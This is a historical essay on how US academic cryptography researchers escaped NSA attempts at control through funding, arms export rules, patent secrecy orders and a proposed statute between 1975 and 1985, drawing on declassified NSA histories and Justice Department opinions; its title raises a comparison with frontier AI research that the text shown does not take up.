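# Why academic cryptography escaped NSA control by the mid-1980s, and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI research

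## What the NSA tried to control and what it had lost by 1985

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency that intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the government's own. Between 1975 and 1985 it used research grants, arms export rules, patent law and a proposed statute to try to gain a say over public cryptography, meaning research on codes, and products using them, developed outside government without secret information. By the mid-1980s its claim over university papers had shrunk to a voluntary review, in which researchers could send the agency a manuscript for comment and were free to ignore the reply. Participants and later writers have explained this outcome in different ways, and their explanations bear on whether a government could gain control of frontier AI research, the work that produces the most capable AI models.

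President Truman created the NSA by secret order in 1952, and for about two decades it had cryptography nearly to itself. In *Privacy on the Line*, Diffie and Landau (2007) find that no significant, openly cryptographic work was published in the United States between Claude Shannon's 1949 paper on secrecy systems and David Kahn's 1967 history, *The Codebreakers*. Whitfield Diffie was one of the researchers who later clashed with the NSA, so the book is partly a participant's account. The NSA also discouraged rivals inside government. Horst Feistel, a cipher designer, lost his Air Force research group when it dissolved in the late 1950s. He then tried to start another at Mitre, a research corporation, but gave up under what people there took to be NSA pressure. He went to IBM, where the agency had less influence.

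### Why open research worried the agency

Codemakers can be fairly open about their methods, just as a combination lock still protects a safe when burglars know how it works. Codebreakers need secrecy because a target who learns that someone is reading its messages will change its ciphers. Diffie and Landau give a British example from 1927, when Parliament made the government admit that it had been reading Soviet messages. The Soviets changed their diplomatic codes within two weeks, and the British official who told the story knew of no success against the new ones up to 1946. The NSA both made and broke codes, and it applied the codebreaker's habits of secrecy to the whole subject.

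*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a study for a National Academies panel, describes why the government feared open publication of cryptography research. Foreign governments might adopt published ciphers that the NSA would struggle to break, or learn from the literature that the ciphers they already used were weak. Open research might also expose flaws in American codes, which stay in service for decades. Some equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was then designing machines to last through 2030.

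Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became NSA director in July 1977, described the first of these fears in an interview with Corrigan-Gibbs (2014): "We were worried that foreign countries would pick up and use cryptography" that the agency could not read. This fear had little to do with American users. Keeping an American paper out of print would ease it only if foreign governments could not get the same ideas elsewhere.

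Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy about codes could itself weaken the country, because businesses were coming to depend on electronic messages that a foreign agent might falsify. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, made much the same argument to his university's lawyer in 1977.

### DES and public-key cryptography

Two developments of the 1970s broke the agency's near-monopoly. The first was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a traditional cipher in which sender and receiver share a secret key. The National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department office that sets standards for federal computers, asked for designs in 1973 and again in 1974. It chose one from IBM and adopted it in 1977 for the government's unclassified data, and banks later used it too. Everything about the cipher is public except the key. A DES key has 56 binary digits, so there are 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion,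 possible keys, and an attacker with no better method has to try them one by one. IBM's original version had a 128-digit key, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), and critics suspected the NSA of wanting a cipher that only it could break. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years. University researchers now had a serious cipher to study and, whether or not the suspicion was justified, a grievance against the NSA.

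Public-key cryptography removes the need for a shared secret key. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which the user keeps secret and uses to open it. Two people who have never met can therefore write to each other in secret without a courier to carry a key between them. The scheme also allows signatures, because if a person's public key unlocks a message, only the holder of the matching private key can have locked it. Diffie and Hellman at Stanford and Ralph Merkle at Berkeley arrived at the idea in 1974–75, and Diffie and Hellman published it in 1976. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical method, RSA. An RSA user picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product together with an exponent. The sender turns the message into a number, raises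 it to that exponent, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by the product. The user reverses this step with a second exponent, which is easy to compute from the two primes. Nobody knew a feasible way to find it without them.

Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified material. The agency therefore could not accuse them of leaking a secret, and it needed another legal basis for restricting them.

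### The attempts at control

The NSA first tried to control research funding. According to Pierce's law-review study, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), the agency claimed in 1975 that it alone had authority to fund research on codes, and tried to stop all such grants by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research at universities. Wallerstein gives a milder account, in which an NSF grantee asked whether the NSA had such a monopoly. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for one. In May 1977 two NSA representatives visited the foundation, which agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment but reserved the right to fund the work anyway. The Senate committee later found that the NSA had put no pressure on the NSF. That finding fits poorly with the June 1975 NSF memoranda that Pierce cites, though the committee did accept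 that NSA officials had voiced concern about certain grants and asked to review them.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that its publications and meetings might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These State Department rules required a licence to export listed arms or "technical data", meaning information about designing, making or using them. Cryptographic devices were on the list, and a wilful violation carried a fine of up to $100,000 and two years in prison. The IEEE still held its symposium at Cornell University that October. Hellman presented two graduate students' work for them because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend. The government took no action.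 The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

The government next turned to patent law. In the spring of 1978 George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, learned that the government had placed a secrecy order on an encryption device he wanted to patent. He faced two years in prison if he disclosed its principles. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both men fought the orders publicly, and the government withdrew Davida's in June and Nicolai's in October.

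Inman sought both legal power and an agreement with researchers. A draft statute to restrict research on codes failed, and in 1979 he warned that the agency would seek legal limits on publication unless universities and industry reached a compromise with it. In the summer of 1980 he wrote to the NSF that publishing the results of research proposed by Adleman and by Rivest would probably do serious harm, and he suggested that both men talk to the NSA about funding instead. Adleman feared that accepting NSA money would lead to his work being classified. The NSF gave him a grant in December 1980 and gave Rivest one in September 1981.

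Voluntary prepublication review came out of the search for a compromise. In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included the agency's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 it proposed a trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply. Only Davida dissented, arguing that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

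Accounts of how well the trial worked conflict. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, both of which it settled with the authors. Two years later, Pierce judged that the system had failed, quoting a 1982 book's claim that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The numbers don't fit that verdict well. Wallerstein estimated that the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a sizeable share of one or two years' output. But MIT routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography results, and a few cooperative institutions may account for much of the total. The National Research Council found the procedure still in effect in 1996, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting chill on research. (It dates the start to 1980, the year the study group formed.) Inman, however, recalls that the procedure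 fell apart after about a decade, as uses of cryptography multiplied.

### What the researchers had escaped, and what they had not

By 1985, university cryptographers had escaped NSA control in the sense that they could publish without a licence and the NSF still funded them. No statute required them to submit their own unclassified research to the NSA or to withhold it, and the existing review was voluntary.

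In July 1984 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, examined a draft of the revised ITAR. The State Department issued the revision that December. The draft's definition of technical data excluded anything published and generally available in bookstores, by subscription or in public libraries, as well as general mathematical and engineering information of only indirect use in defence. Under that definition, a journal article fell outside the licensing rules once it was in print. The exclusion did not settle whether an author needed a licence to publish the article in the first place, but researchers had been publishing without permission since 1976, and the histories of the dispute record no prosecution.

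The U.S. Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) notes that under the draft, an American researcher would still need written consent to disclose unpublished technical data to a foreign student, a foreign visitor at a seminar or even a foreign friend. The Office thought some uses of this rule would be a prior restraint, a legal bar on speech before publication, which US courts presume unconstitutional. Publishing a paper was safe in 1985, but informally discussing unpublished results with a doctoral student from abroad was less clearly so.

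The NSA also went on reading cryptography proposals sent to the NSF. Adleman's 1980 grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publishing it for up to sixty days while the government decided. MIT objected to these terms and negotiated different ones for Rivest. An executive order of April 1982 then made grantees the first to judge whether their results needed protection. The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest after the NSA had objected. This is strong evidence against Pierce's conclusion, based on the review of proposals, that the NSA had "acquired control" of NSF funding for the field. It does not rule out a less visible influence, since a researcher who trimmed a proposal to avoid trouble, or never sent one, would have left no record.

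Cryptography researchers and their papers had escaped NSA control by 1985, but commercial products had gained little freedom. Companies still needed licences to export most encryption products, and the NSA still had strong influence over federal standards. Inventors who applied for patents could still receive secrecy orders.

### Five explanations and three tests

Five explanations compete for this outcome. Each is a claim about cause, and each would have left different traces.

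1. Demand from banks and business protected the research. Firms needed encryption for computer data and money transfers, and officials held back from restricting work on which those firms depended. For this to be right, the demand must have been real, or at least confidently expected, by the late 1970s.
2. Justice Department doubts took away the agency's legal weapon. In 1978 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that using ITAR against privately developed cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional, and without ITAR the NSA had no existing law that reached an ordinary paper. Pierce stresses that the opinion was internal and did not bind anyone, so a good deal turns on who knew of it and whether they acted on it.
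3. Research had spread abroad. If foreign scientists could produce the same results, silence at American universities would have cost the country its own progress and denied little to foreign governments, and officials gave up once they saw this.
4. Hostile press coverage made control too expensive politically. Reports on the Meyer letter and the secrecy orders turned a technical quarrel into one about free speech, drew in Congress, and pushed the NSA towards negotiation. Hellman, looking back, said that on freedom to publish "the press was all on our side".
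5. The agency preferred to control exported products. What it feared was strong encryption in foreign hands, and a foreign ministry needs working equipment more than it needs a theorem. Export-side controls, meaning limits on what may leave the country as opposed to limits on research at home, gave the NSA most of what it wanted, and so it let the papers go.

Unlike the other four explanations, which describe a defeat for the NSA, the export explanation describes a bargain the agency could accept. A defeat and a bargain are hard to tell apart afterwards, because an organisation that has lost one means of control will naturally rely on those it has left. In Corrigan-Gibbs's account, NSA officials saw that they would struggle to win public support for suppressing papers, and turned to research funding and standards instead. The causes can also reinforce one another. For instance, newspaper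 stories may have led officials to ask for legal advice, and commercial demand may have given Congress a reason to listen to professors.

Three tests help to tell them apart. The first is timing, or whether a condition was present when someone made the decision it is supposed to explain. The decisions that matter are the IEEE's choice to go ahead in October 1977, the withdrawal of the secrecy orders in 1978, the NSF's awards in 1980 and 1981, the study group's rejection of compulsory review, the NSA's acceptance of voluntary review by April 1982, and the ITAR revision of December 1984. A condition may have arisen in time to affect only some of these. For example, the NSA had certified more than 400 products using DES by 1986, according to the National Research Council, but a market of that size can't help explain the 1977 decision unless people already expected it then.

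Mechanism is harder to establish, because it requires a document showing that the condition influenced someone with the power to decide. The best evidence is a memorandum or minutes from the time. An interview given decades later, such as Inman's, is weaker because he already knew the outcome. The lack of a document proves little when so much of the agency's record remains secret.

Testing whether a condition was necessary means checking whether other fields escaped control without it. If even one did, the condition was not necessary in general, though it may still have mattered for cryptography. If none did, the explanation remains possible but unproven, because fields differ in many ways at once. Cryptography was also an unusual field. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and a single agency with the expertise to judge their papers. He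 doubted that the same was true of other sciences.

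## What the NSA's own secret histories say

Two accounts that NSA staff wrote for their colleagues have been declassified, and they are the closest thing to inside testimony on why the agency failed to control academic cryptography. Inman and Hellman also gave interviews decades later, but none of these four sources is neutral.

### The witnesses

The earlier account, *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), is a set of lectures for newcomers to the agency, with five pages on public cryptography. The NSA classified the volume Secret and barred foreigners from seeing it, so David Boak had no outside readers to persuade. He also didn't know the outcome, because in July 1981 the NSA had not yet accepted voluntary review. But he worked on the side of the agency that protects American communications, and codebreakers might have given a different account. He had also taken part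 in the events, as one of the two officials who visited the National Science Foundation in 1977. Censors still withhold some passages, including part of his discussion of public-key cryptography.

Thomas Johnson wrote the Top Secret history *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1998) for the NSA's own history office, about twenty years after the events. The office's director recommended it to everyone in the intelligence services. Johnson had the deputy directors' files and four interviews with Inman, and retired NSA officials read and corrected his drafts. He portrays Inman very favorably. His account of public cryptography relies on a single article from the agency's in-house journal, "NSA Comes Out of the Closet" (1996), whose author's name is still secret. If that article is wrong about the choices Inman faced, Johnson's account is wrong too.

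Secrecy made Johnson franker than the agency had been in public. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that in January 1979 Inman called the charge that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". According to Johnson, the agency strengthened the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys, but also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Censors had blacked out the figure 48 in an earlier release of his book, and the remaining redactions may hide similar details.

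Corrigan-Gibbs interviewed Inman and Hellman for Stanford's magazine in 2014, more than 35 years after the quarrel. By then the two men were friends. Hellman regretted listening to his ego during the fight, which may have made him generous to the other side. Corrigan-Gibbs had also read the declassified NSA history, so where his narrative agrees with Johnson's, both often rely on the same evidence, and only the interviews add independent evidence.

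### Three options and a draft law

Inman took over around the time Joseph Meyer sent his letter to the IEEE. Johnson agrees with the Senate committee that Meyer sent it on his own, but adds that Meyer had been pushing the idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under discussion. Meyer's colleagues were arguing over whether the arms export rules could reach academic work that nobody intended to export. So the NSA seems to have had doubts about those rules before the Justice Department raised any.

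That autumn and winter, Inman had two groups study the problem. One, a committee of senior officials, gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask businesses and universities to comply voluntarily.

Doing nothing had serious backers, including G Group, whose codebreakers worked on Third World countries. G Group argued that any public discussion would make governments think harder about their own codes, and that some would then buy better machines. A campaign to restrict research would itself be such a discussion. G Group had a lot to lose, since a panel that Inman appointed in 1979 found its codebreaking at an all-time peak.

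The agency had already split in a similar way over DES. Its codebreakers feared that a good public cipher would spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. Other officials had just learned how much the Soviet Union was picking up from the telephone calls of American agencies and defence firms, and they thought protecting those calls was more important than reading foreign communications. NSA officials in the 1970s therefore disagreed about whether to stop public cryptography, and even some of those who feared it most preferred to keep quiet about it rather than try to control it.

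Inman did not take G Group's advice. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the senior officials thought the damage already too serious to ignore, and Inman tried legislation first. Daniel Silver, the agency's chief lawyer, circulated a draft Cryptologic Information Protection Act, which would have created a U.S. Cryptologic Board with power to restrict the spread of sensitive information about codes for up to five years. Anyone who defied the board would have risked five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The prison term was more than double the maximum under the arms export rules, though the fine was a tenth as large.

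Johnson calls the draft "dead on arrival" and finds no evidence that anyone seriously considered it. He attributes this to a mood in Congress and the White House that favored freeing American commerce from Pentagon restrictions. President Carter had just given the Commerce Department some of the NSA's responsibilities, and the two agencies were soon rivals. Johnson had seen the files and his explanation is plausible, but he quotes no congressman or White House official on the bill itself. The bill never got a hearing, so little record exists of who objected to it or why.

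While the legislation stalled, the agency kept using its existing powers. In April 1978 it had to decide whether to ask for a secrecy order on Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes the 1996 article's account. Neither the research directorate nor the communications-security directorate thought the device worth classifying. Howard Rosenblum, a deputy director, wrote that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The codebreaking directorate wanted the order anyway, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". Boak seems to have had such cases in mind when he told newcomers that colleagues could claim irreparable harm where there was little or none. His example was the agency's past insistence on secret patents for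 "trivial devices".

By April 1978 Inman had been through the uproar over the Meyer letter and had read his committee's options, but he was still willing to silence a private inventor on a divided vote. The agency's conduct had not yet changed, at least for patents.

### Suspicion after Watergate

Johnson blames the trouble over DES on bad timing. In 1975, after the Watergate scandal, Senate and House committees led by Frank Church and Otis Pike investigated the intelligence agencies. Johnson complains that the public grouped the NSA with the CIA and the FBI and never noticed the conclusions that cleared the NSA. After that, he argues, any proposal that made the agency seem to be inspecting private American communications was bound to be unpopular.

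The complaint is a little self-serving. Johnson's own book has sections on Shamrock and Minaret, programs under which the NSA had collected telegrams to and from the United States and watched for the names of particular Americans, so people had some reason to distrust the agency. But their distrust could have had an effect whether or not it was fair.

Boak had given much the same explanation in 1981, when the events were recent, and he tied it to a 1977 directive on who should protect information. By mid-1976, he said, academic attacks on the agency had become bitter, and the basic challenge was whether an intelligence organisation should have authority over citizens' privacy in the "post-Watergate climate": "In short, could we be trusted?" The new Carter administration ordered a review. The directive followed eleven months later, in November 1977. It left the NSA to protect information bearing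 on national security and made Commerce responsible for protecting the rest.

This explanation fits the timing, because the hearings came before every decision in the dispute. It also offers a reasonably good mechanism, since Boak names the review and the directive that resulted from the distrust. But neither he nor Johnson links the distrust to the freedom to publish. The directive covered who should protect telephone calls and computer data, not what professors could publish. Because of it, the NSA was no longer the only agency speaking for the government on codes, which must have made a publication law harder to win support for.

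### Why the agency had little leverage

Boak told his newcomers that government "leverage" over academic research was "rather limited", and he went through the possibilities one at a time.

One option was to treat codes like nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act restricts private work on bomb design, at least in theory, and Corrigan-Gibbs reports that Inman's draft law followed similar lines. Boak describes the agency's attempts to argue from that precedent as "half-hearted". He says the public saw no danger in ciphers comparable to that of a bomb. He adds that academics had defended the publication of atomic secrets, including instructions for building a bomb, despite the law. On this account, a statute on cryptography would have needed public fear to pass, and might not have worked even then.

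He also conceded that the academics had a point about how hard it was to separate cryptography from other mathematics. Mathematicians who study computational complexity, or how hard problems are to solve, often work on problems similar to those that make a cipher hard to break. A rule against research on codes would either have missed much of the relevant work or covered people who had no interest in secrecy.

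Control over funding looked more promising. The government paid for the overwhelming majority of serious unclassified research on codes, through the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. But Boak said that most of the officials who awarded the grants had come from universities and shared the academics' worries about freedom of research. He had seen this himself when he visited the foundation in 1977. According to Johnson, John Pasta, the head of the foundation's division for mathematical and computer research, turned the NSA down, believing that academic freedom was at stake.

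After the Office of Naval Research helped pay for the work behind RSA, Inman went to see its director and, according to Johnson, secured a commitment that it would coordinate future grants of this sort with the NSA. The office was part of the Defense Department. The National Science Foundation, which was not, turned down the same request at about the same time. This contrast is some of the best evidence in either history that independent grant officials were important.

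Johnson also blames an oversight by the NSA, which had reviewed Rivest's application to the foundation before RSA existed. The application was worded so generally that the reviewers "did not spot the threat" and returned it without comment. Researchers working in secret had found the same method five years earlier, and the NSA still regarded it as classified.

It's doubtful that this mistake mattered much. Pasta would not have let the NSA veto the grant, so an alert reviewer could only have objected. Diffie and Hellman's paper was already in print, so other people were free to look for a practical version. The agency's experts might not have been alarmed anyway. As late as 1981, Boak was telling newcomers that public-key cryptography was probably not the wave of the future. He objected that the keys would have to be about 1,000 bits long, that a sender could not decrypt his own message to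 check it, and that an impostor could hand out his own key and pose as anybody. Johnson calls the proposal a threat, but he wrote knowing that the NSA had since used part of the RSA technique in its own secure telephones.

### From legislation to persuasion

Johnson traces Inman's change of approach to a meeting at Berkeley early in his time as director. Inman faced a room of hostile faculty, and "for an hour it was a dialogue of the deaf". Then Michael Heyman, a vice chancellor, asked his colleagues what they would do if Inman was telling the truth and publication did endanger national security. The mood changed at once, and they began to discuss compromises. The faculty wanted a broker both sides could trust. Inman took the idea to Richard Atkinson, the director of the National Science Foundation, who suggested the American Council on Education.

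This story may be too neat. Johnson's source is a 1986 interview with Norman Boardman, not any of his four interviews with Inman. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) also describes the next step differently, with Atkinson visiting the NSA in September 1978 and proposing that the agency pay for some unclassified research itself. Both meetings may have taken place, but the usual version, in which one remark at Berkeley leads straight to voluntary review, probably simplifies a slower negotiation.

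Inman remembered his trip to California differently from Johnson's account, in which the professors come to understand Inman's problem. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he went to find out why clever young researchers cared about encryption, since as far as he knew only governments and drug dealers bought it. They persuaded him that business computers were going to need protection and that the government would not provide it. If Inman's version is right, expected commercial demand was one of the reasons the agency softened. But by 2014 he was worried about foreign theft from American companies, and he told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now want good commercial encryption sooner. That may have affected his memory of what he learned in the 1970s.

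In January 1979 Inman made his case to an association of military and industrial communications specialists, in what Johnson says was the first public speech by an NSA director. Inman called for a dialogue with researchers, but he also warned that the uncontrolled spread of knowledge about codes was a serious danger and that the government might sometimes have to restrict it. He even acknowledged that the agency broke codes, remarking that it would not stay in the business without an occasional success. Some people worried that the government had too much power over private work on codes, he said, but "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little" (quoted in *Regulating Contested Reality*, Technology's Stories).

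That sentence is stronger evidence than most of the later recollections because Inman said it while he was still in charge. It shows that he considered existing law, including the arms export rules, inadequate. He had an obvious motive for saying so, since he wanted new powers or at least a bargain, and he did not say what had convinced him.

The council's study group gave Inman the bargain. Johnson describes the result as "a procedure for prior restraint", although he says in the same paragraph that submission would be voluntary. He is pleased that Hellman voted for it, after what he calls "private jawboning" by Inman. He also reports that Hellman was later among the first to apply for the NSA's research grants. Boak, writing as the trial was being arranged, expected the outcome to depend more on the good will of influential academics than on laws or money, and he seems to have seen winning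 that good will as the only approach left. He had noticed that the people who governed universities were more willing to listen than the "young Turk" professors.

### Which explanations the insiders name

The table compares the four witnesses on the five explanations, then on the other causes they mention. The last column covers only what Inman and Hellman themselves recalled.

| Cause | Johnson | Boak | Inman and Hellman, in Corrigan-Gibbs |
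|---|---|---|---|
| Demand from banks and business | In part: the wish to free commerce helped to sink the draft law | Names it as a reason the field grew, but saw no rush to buy | Both recall an expected need; Inman says actual demand was weak |
| Justice Department doubts | Not named | Not named | Not named, though Hellman cites the First Amendment |
| Spread of research abroad | Not named | Not named | Not named |
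| Hostile press | Yes, over the Meyer letter | Mentions bad publicity, without saying it was decisive | Yes, both |
| Preference for controlling exports | Not named | Says controls eased the worry about products, not papers | Not named |
| Distrust of intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Independent grant officials | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Failure to spot the RSA proposal | Yes | Not named | Not named |
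| Codebreakers' fear of publicity | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| No danger the public could see | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Difficulty of separating codes from mathematics | Not named | Yes | Not named |

The silence about the Justice Department is surprising, given how much weight other writers put on its 1978 opinion. Censorship probably doesn't explain it, because the censors justified most of their cuts in these pages as protecting intelligence methods or foreign relations, and a legal opinion about publishing would hardly qualify. Perhaps the opinion did not circulate widely in the agency, or it only confirmed what the staff already suspected about the arms export rules. Boak's remark about limited leverage would fit whether the agency had lost a legal tool or had never trusted it. Hellman thought free speech would have defeated a new law in practice as well as in court. He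 said researchers whom the government stopped from publishing would "give 100 talks" before submitting the paper.

The insiders' accounts omit research abroad as an explanation and also contain evidence against it. Boak says the agency was concerned mainly because it feared that first-class American mathematicians would educate the countries whose messages it read. G Group argued for keeping quiet on a similar belief, that those countries did not yet know how weak their codes were. Officials who believed this had not concluded that foreigners would get the same results without American help. If the spread of research abroad did weaken the case for control, it must have done so for people other than the NSA officials whose views Boak and Johnson recorded.

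## The Justice Department's opinions on arms export rules and publication

Boak and Johnson leave the Justice Department out of their histories, but Inman, then the NSA's director, knew of its 1978 opinion against applying the arms export rules to private research on codes. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Inman testified in March 1980 that he had "argued very strongly" against this view at the time, and that the general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department also disagreed with it. It is less clear whether the opinion changed anything the NSA or the State Department did.

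### How the rules could reach a lecture

Suppose that in 1978 a professor wanted to present a new encryption method at a conference. ITAR's list of arms included cipher machines, and its definition of technical data covered any unclassified information that someone could use, or adapt for use, in designing, making or operating a listed item. An engineer could build the professor's method into a cipher machine, so the method counted as technical data even if the professor had never built anything. A second clause covered any technology that advanced the state of the art in a field of significant military use.

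The definition of "export" covered mailing data abroad, carrying it there, and disclosing it to a foreign national inside the United States, for instance at a symposium. Even one foreign student in the audience made a lecture an export, and the professor needed a licence to give it.

The State Department's Office of Munitions Control handled applications. It first sent those for cryptography to the NSA for a technical evaluation, then checked them against foreign policy. In practice, the agency that most wanted the professor to keep quiet would give the first opinion on whether he could speak. The office could refuse a licence whenever it thought an export inadvisable for world peace, national security or foreign policy.

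ITAR exempted published information, but the exemption was circular for new results. A contractor for the Commerce Department pointed out in a 1980 memorandum that a paper was exempt once it was published, but the government could treat publishing it as the violation. A footnote in the rules also made the person who wanted to publish responsible for getting government approval.

The licensing requirement made ITAR a prior restraint. An ordinary criminal law lets people speak and then requires the government to prove in court that they broke it. Under a licensing rule, an official can silence someone before any judge has reviewed the matter, simply by not answering the application. ITAR's standards for refusal were also so loose that an applicant could hardly argue that the official had misapplied them.

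### The 1978 opinion

Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked the Justice Department for advice. Assistant Attorney General John Harmon answered on May 11, 1978, ten months after the Meyer letter, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. He concluded that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional for work by scientists and mathematicians in the private sector, because it was a prior restraint on the publication of cryptographic ideas and lacked meaningful safeguards.

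Harmon closed by suggesting that a requirement to submit cryptographic information before publication "might meet First Amendment standards" if it came with procedural safeguards and precise guidelines. His colleagues later summarised this as two conditions. The State Department would have to define its grounds for refusing a licence closely enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Whenever it barred a disclosure, the government would have to go to court promptly to defend the decision, so that the researcher did not have to sue.

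The Justice Department's lawyers thought these two changes might be enough even if ITAR still covered the same range of papers and talks. That was a large concession to the NSA, but the agency would have had to explain to a judge, quickly and in each case, why a piece of mathematics was dangerous. This would not have been easy for an agency that was reluctant to explain its fears even to a friendly committee.

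### A rocket firm and a university lecturer

Inman told the subcommittee he was pleased that a court decision supported his position. He meant *United States v. Edler Industries*, decided by a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, in 1978. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) sets out the facts. Edler, an American aerospace company, agreed to give a French firm data and help with a tape-wrapping technique. The State Department refused the export licences, and Edler sent the information anyway. When the government prosecuted, Edler argued that the information was protected speech, but it was convicted at trial.

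The appeals court read the licensing requirement narrowly and found it constitutional on that reading. ITAR could cover only data "significantly and directly related" to particular items on the munitions list. If the data had peaceful uses too, the exporter also had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended a prohibited use. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial court had read the rules too broadly.

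Inman could fairly say that a court had upheld ITAR, but the ruling less clearly helped him against academics. Edler had a contract with a foreign customer, unlike Diffie and Hellman. The Justice Department took the same view in a letter of August 29, 1978, writing that the decision helped with blueprints for military equipment but did not settle the question of cryptographic ideas. H. Miles Foy, a Justice Department lawyer, told the House subcommittee in 1980 that officials were still working out how to regulate dangerous cryptographic information in cases unlike Edler's.

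The 1981 opinion explains the distinction more fully. The Office of Munitions Control had proposed a revision of ITAR in December 1980 and asked whether it was constitutional. Theodore Olson, who now headed the Office of Legal Counsel, sorted the exports covered by the draft according to the speaker's connection to whoever would use the data.

The government could require a licence from an exporter who had agreed to help a foreign enterprise. Olson compared such an exporter to someone who joins a plot to rob a bank and gives the robbers the information they need. The First Amendment does not protect what that person tells the robbers, because it is part of the crime. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because a French company breaks no American law by making rocket parts in France. But he thought the government's interest in keeping sensitive technology from foreign firms was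 strong enough to justify controlling Americans who helped them. The government could probably also require a licence from a company that disclosed technical data in order to sell something, since courts protected advertising less than other speech.

The government could not, however, require a licence from a speaker with no link to any foreign enterprise, even if he had reason to know that someone might take the data abroad and use it to make arms. The only exception was something like a grave and immediate threat to national security. Olson's examples of such speakers were a university lecturer presenting unclassified technical information and an engineer discussing theory at home with foreign friends. Almost all academic cryptographers were in the same position as the lecturer.

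Later that month Olson applied the same reasoning to the Commerce Department's separate export rules for civilian goods with possible military uses. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981), he objected to a draft that exempted basic research but required licences for applied research. He thought the distinction was too fine to determine who needed permission to speak. He doubted, for example, that courts would make a professor get a licence before telling foreign students something useful for overhauling computer chips.

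### How the State Department changed the rules

The State Department narrowed its claims in stages, and it gave up control over printed papers well before it gave up control over conversation.

| Rules | Printing a paper in the United States | Telling foreigners about unpublished technical data | General mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in 1978 | Exempt once in print, but a footnote told authors to get approval | Needed a licence | No clear exemption |
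| Guidance of February 1980 | No approval needed | Still needed approval | Outside the rules, unless meant for direct use in cipher equipment |
| Proposal of December 1980 | Exempt once published | Needed a licence abroad, and usually at home only if the speaker had reason to know the data would leave the country | Exempt if nobody could reasonably expect a direct use in arms |
| Draft of mid-1984 | Outside the definition of technical data once published | Needed a licence at home or abroad, unless an exemption applied | Outside the definition if only indirectly useful in defence |

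The Office of Munitions Control issued the 1980 guidance in a newsletter. It disowned the troublesome footnote, saying that the footnote did not "establish a prepublication review requirement". For journals this was the most important change, and it came almost five years before the final revision. But the office also said that technical data included algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", and it warned that academic talks and informal discussions could still need approval. A cryptographer could therefore publish a new cipher without asking the State Department, but might need its approval to explain the cipher to a foreign visitor before publication.

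The House Committee on Government Operations thought the newsletter clarified little. It went to about 1,200 registered manufacturers and exporters, presumably few of them mathematicians, and to the members of the Public Cryptography Study Group. By September 1980 the Office of Munitions Control knew of no significant comment on it and had issued no licences that year for cryptographic technical data. Researchers were still giving talks, so they seem to have either thought the remaining rule did not apply to them or ignored it.

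The 1984 draft was less generous than it looks. It removed published information and general mathematics from the definition of technical data, whereas the previous draft had included them but exempted them from the rules. The U.S. Department of Justice saw no substantive difference, because the same information escaped the rules either way. The new draft also broadened the definition of "export." The 1980 proposal had generally covered disclosures inside the United States only when the speaker knew, or had reason to know, that the data would go abroad. The 1984 draft dropped that condition and relied on its list of exemptions to protect speakers.

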